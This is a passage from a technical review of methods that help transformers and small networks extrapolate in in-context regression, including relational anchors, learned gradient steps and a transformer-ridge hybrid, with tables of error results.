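| Standard transformer | 0.109 | 0.213 | 1.50 |
| With learned window | 0.368 | 0.056 | 0.81 |
| With differences | 0.073 | 0.163 | 1.11 |
| With both | 0.069 | 0.085 | 1.06 |

Using differences reduced the error on all three families. The window greatly reduced the error on waves but more than tripled it on lines, perhaps because of the noise. A slope estimated from five points has a typical error of about 0.03 per step, which adds up to 0.3 after ten steps. With all 20 points, the error after ten steps is 0.04.

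Segert and Cohen report the lowest overall error for the model with both changes. However, the plain average of its three errors is 0.41, the same as for the model with only the window, so the advantage of combining the changes is uncertain. On random curves, even the best possible predictor would have an error of at least 0.64, because the observed points don't determine how the curve continues. The model with only the window came fairly close to that limit.

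The spread of the 20 separate estimates also measures uncertainty, but not reliably. With differences alone, the average spread was too small on random curves (0.40 instead of 0.80) and too large on sine waves (0.24 instead of 0.1).

### Learning the step from one function to another

Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, use a more structured method, the Relational Task Extrapolator. It predicts an unfamiliar function by applying a learned change to a familiar one. In their example, a cannon's test shots had launch speeds between 30 and 60. To predict the path of a shot at speed 65, the method takes the recorded path for speed 60 and applies the change it has learned for a speed increase of 5.

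The network trains on pairs of known functions. It receives the values of one function and the size of the change between the two, and learns to predict the other. At test time it has only a few points from the new function. A second, small network turns these points into a list of numbers that describes the function. The method then finds the training function, called the anchor, whose description is most similar. It treats the difference between the two descriptions as the change to apply.

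This works best when the same change has the same effect everywhere. For f(x) = ax², raising a by 1 adds x², whether a starts at 1.5 or 2.5. At x = 2, the values for a = 1.5 and a = 2.5 are 6 and 10, so the step adds 4. Adding 4 to the anchor value at a = 2.5 gives 14, the correct value for a = 3.5. The anchor and the step are both familiar from training, even if no training function had a coefficient as large as 3.5.

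Ousherovitch and Wang tested the method under coefficient shift on five families of functions. The direct model in the table predicts from the few known points and the function's description, without an anchor.

| Family | Coefficient that changes | Training range | Test range | MSE, direct model | MSE, relational method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratics | Coefficient of x² | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 120,000 | 733 |
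| Cubics | Cubic coefficient | 0.5 to 2.5 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 2.86 | 1.53 |
| Exponentials | Growth rate | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| Line plus sine wave | Slope | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.051 |
| Line plus triangle wave | Slope | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.048 |

The gain ranges from a factor of about 1.6 for exponentials to more than 160 for quadratics. The simplicity of the step can't fully explain this pattern, because the error on cubics only roughly halved, even though raising the cubic coefficient also has the same effect everywhere.

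Giving the direct model the true value of the changing coefficient hardly helped. Its error was still 118,000 on quadratics and 3.24 on cubics. The model could not use a coefficient outside the training range even when given its value, so failure to identify the function was not its main problem.

These shifts are small, with test coefficients at most 1.4 times the largest in training. For more distant functions, Ousherovitch and Wang divided the change into several small steps. The relational method still did better than the direct model, but its errors accumulated. On exponentials, its error was 59% lower after three steps and only 16% lower after four.

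In tests on new classes of function, predicting degree-9 polynomials from lower-degree anchors reduced the error from 0.58 to 0.37. Supplying the correct anchor and the new coefficient reduced it to 0.05, so much of the remaining difficulty was in choosing the right anchor. For these tests, the training data also had to specify how the functions were related.

All the experiments on numerical functions used small MLPs, not transformers. The MLPs had no normalisation, so their outputs had no fixed upper limit. A transformer trained to apply the same steps would still have a fixed upper limit on its outputs if it kept its final normalisation.

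### Training on the steps of gradient descent

For linear functions, the training process can also teach the model part of a known algorithm. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* starts from the finding that softmax transformers multiply numbers imprecisely. It replaces attention with gated convolutions, layers that multiply two quantities directly. One quantity comes from the current position, and the other combines information across positions. The gradient of the squared error,

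$$\sum_i (w\cdot x_i-y_i)\,x_i,$$

consists entirely of sums and products, so a few such layers can compute it exactly.

Even with the changed layers, the new model was no more precise than a standard transformer when trained to solve the whole regression problem. The researchers therefore trained it only to compute the gradient from the examples and a current guess for w. An ordinary program then subtracts a multiple of the model's output from the guess and calls the model again with the updated guess.

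Training to high precision also required changes to the optimiser. Random differences between batches of training problems eventually outweighed the useful signal, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate based on how consistent the batches were and averaged successive updates. A three-layer model then computed the gradient with an MSE of about 10⁻¹³. Applying this model repeatedly solved regression problems with an MSE of about 10⁻¹², whereas the best transformers trained on the whole problem levelled off near 10⁻⁸.

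Under coefficient shift, accuracy fell 10,000 times less than it did for a standard transformer. Linear attention, trained in the same way, also reached high precision inside the training range, but outside it was almost as inaccurate as the standard transformer, and its repeated steps eventually diverged. Neither exact multiplication nor high precision in training therefore guaranteed extrapolation.

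The relevant properties of the inputs stayed fixed throughout the test, so the same step size worked for every prompt. Larger inputs would need a smaller step, which the program outside the model could calculate for each prompt.

Moving more of the algorithm into the model was difficult. The researchers trained models to perform up to four steps at once, with an MSE of about 10⁻¹⁰, but could not train deeper ones stably without LayerNorm. Adding LayerNorm made the results more than 1,000 times less precise.

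### Building in the whole fit

The transformer-ridge hybrid of Naim and colleagues leaves none of the fitting to the transformer. A 12-layer transformer receives only the inputs and turns each one into 16 numbers, called features. The researchers add a constant, which gives a vector ψ of 17 numbers for each input. A fixed formula then fits the context labels to these features by ridge regression:

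$$\hat w=\big(\Psi^\top\Psi+\lambda I\big)^{-1}\Psi^\top y,\qquad \hat y=\psi\cdot\hat w.$$

The rows of Ψ are the features of the context inputs, y lists their labels, and ψ holds the features of the query. The small penalty λ = 0.001 keeps the calculation stable when there are few examples. Training adjusts the transformer so that the features lead to good predictions.

The hybrid uses the labels only in the ridge formula, so scaling the labels scales its predictions by the same factor. Its squared error should therefore grow in proportion to σ², and the measured errors on straight lines approximately follow this relationship.

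| σ | Hybrid, measured MSE | Expected from σ = 1 (0.0007σ²) | Standard transformer, measured MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.000009 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.0028 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 4.29 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.034 | 10.36 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 27.06 |

At σ = 10, the hybrid's error is more than 300 times lower than the standard transformer's and about 0.2% of the error from always predicting zero. But inside the training range, its error is almost 80 times higher than the standard transformer's.

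The transformer may add little in this case. The hybrid's error was more than 30 times as large as that of kernel ridge regression with a polynomial kernel, which needs no training, at both σ = 1 and σ = 10. Both methods used the same penalty, so the penalty alone is unlikely to explain the hybrid's larger error. The learned features are a more likely cause because they depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The same x can therefore have different features at different positions, and one set of weights may not fit them all exactly.

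Coefficient shift is also an especially easy test for this design because the transformer never receives the labels and the inputs stay between −1 and 1, so its part of the task is the same as in training. A query at x = 2.8 would require features that the transformer never produced in training. If the feature vectors have a maximum length, as they would after a final normalisation, the prediction is bounded for any given context, even when the ridge formula has found the right weights.

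The hybrid depends on choosing the right fitting rule in advance. Ridge regression suits straight lines because any line can be written as a weighted sum of features and the correct prediction grows in proportion to the labels. Naim and colleagues point out that in many real applications nobody knows the right rule, and the model is supposed to work it out from the examples.
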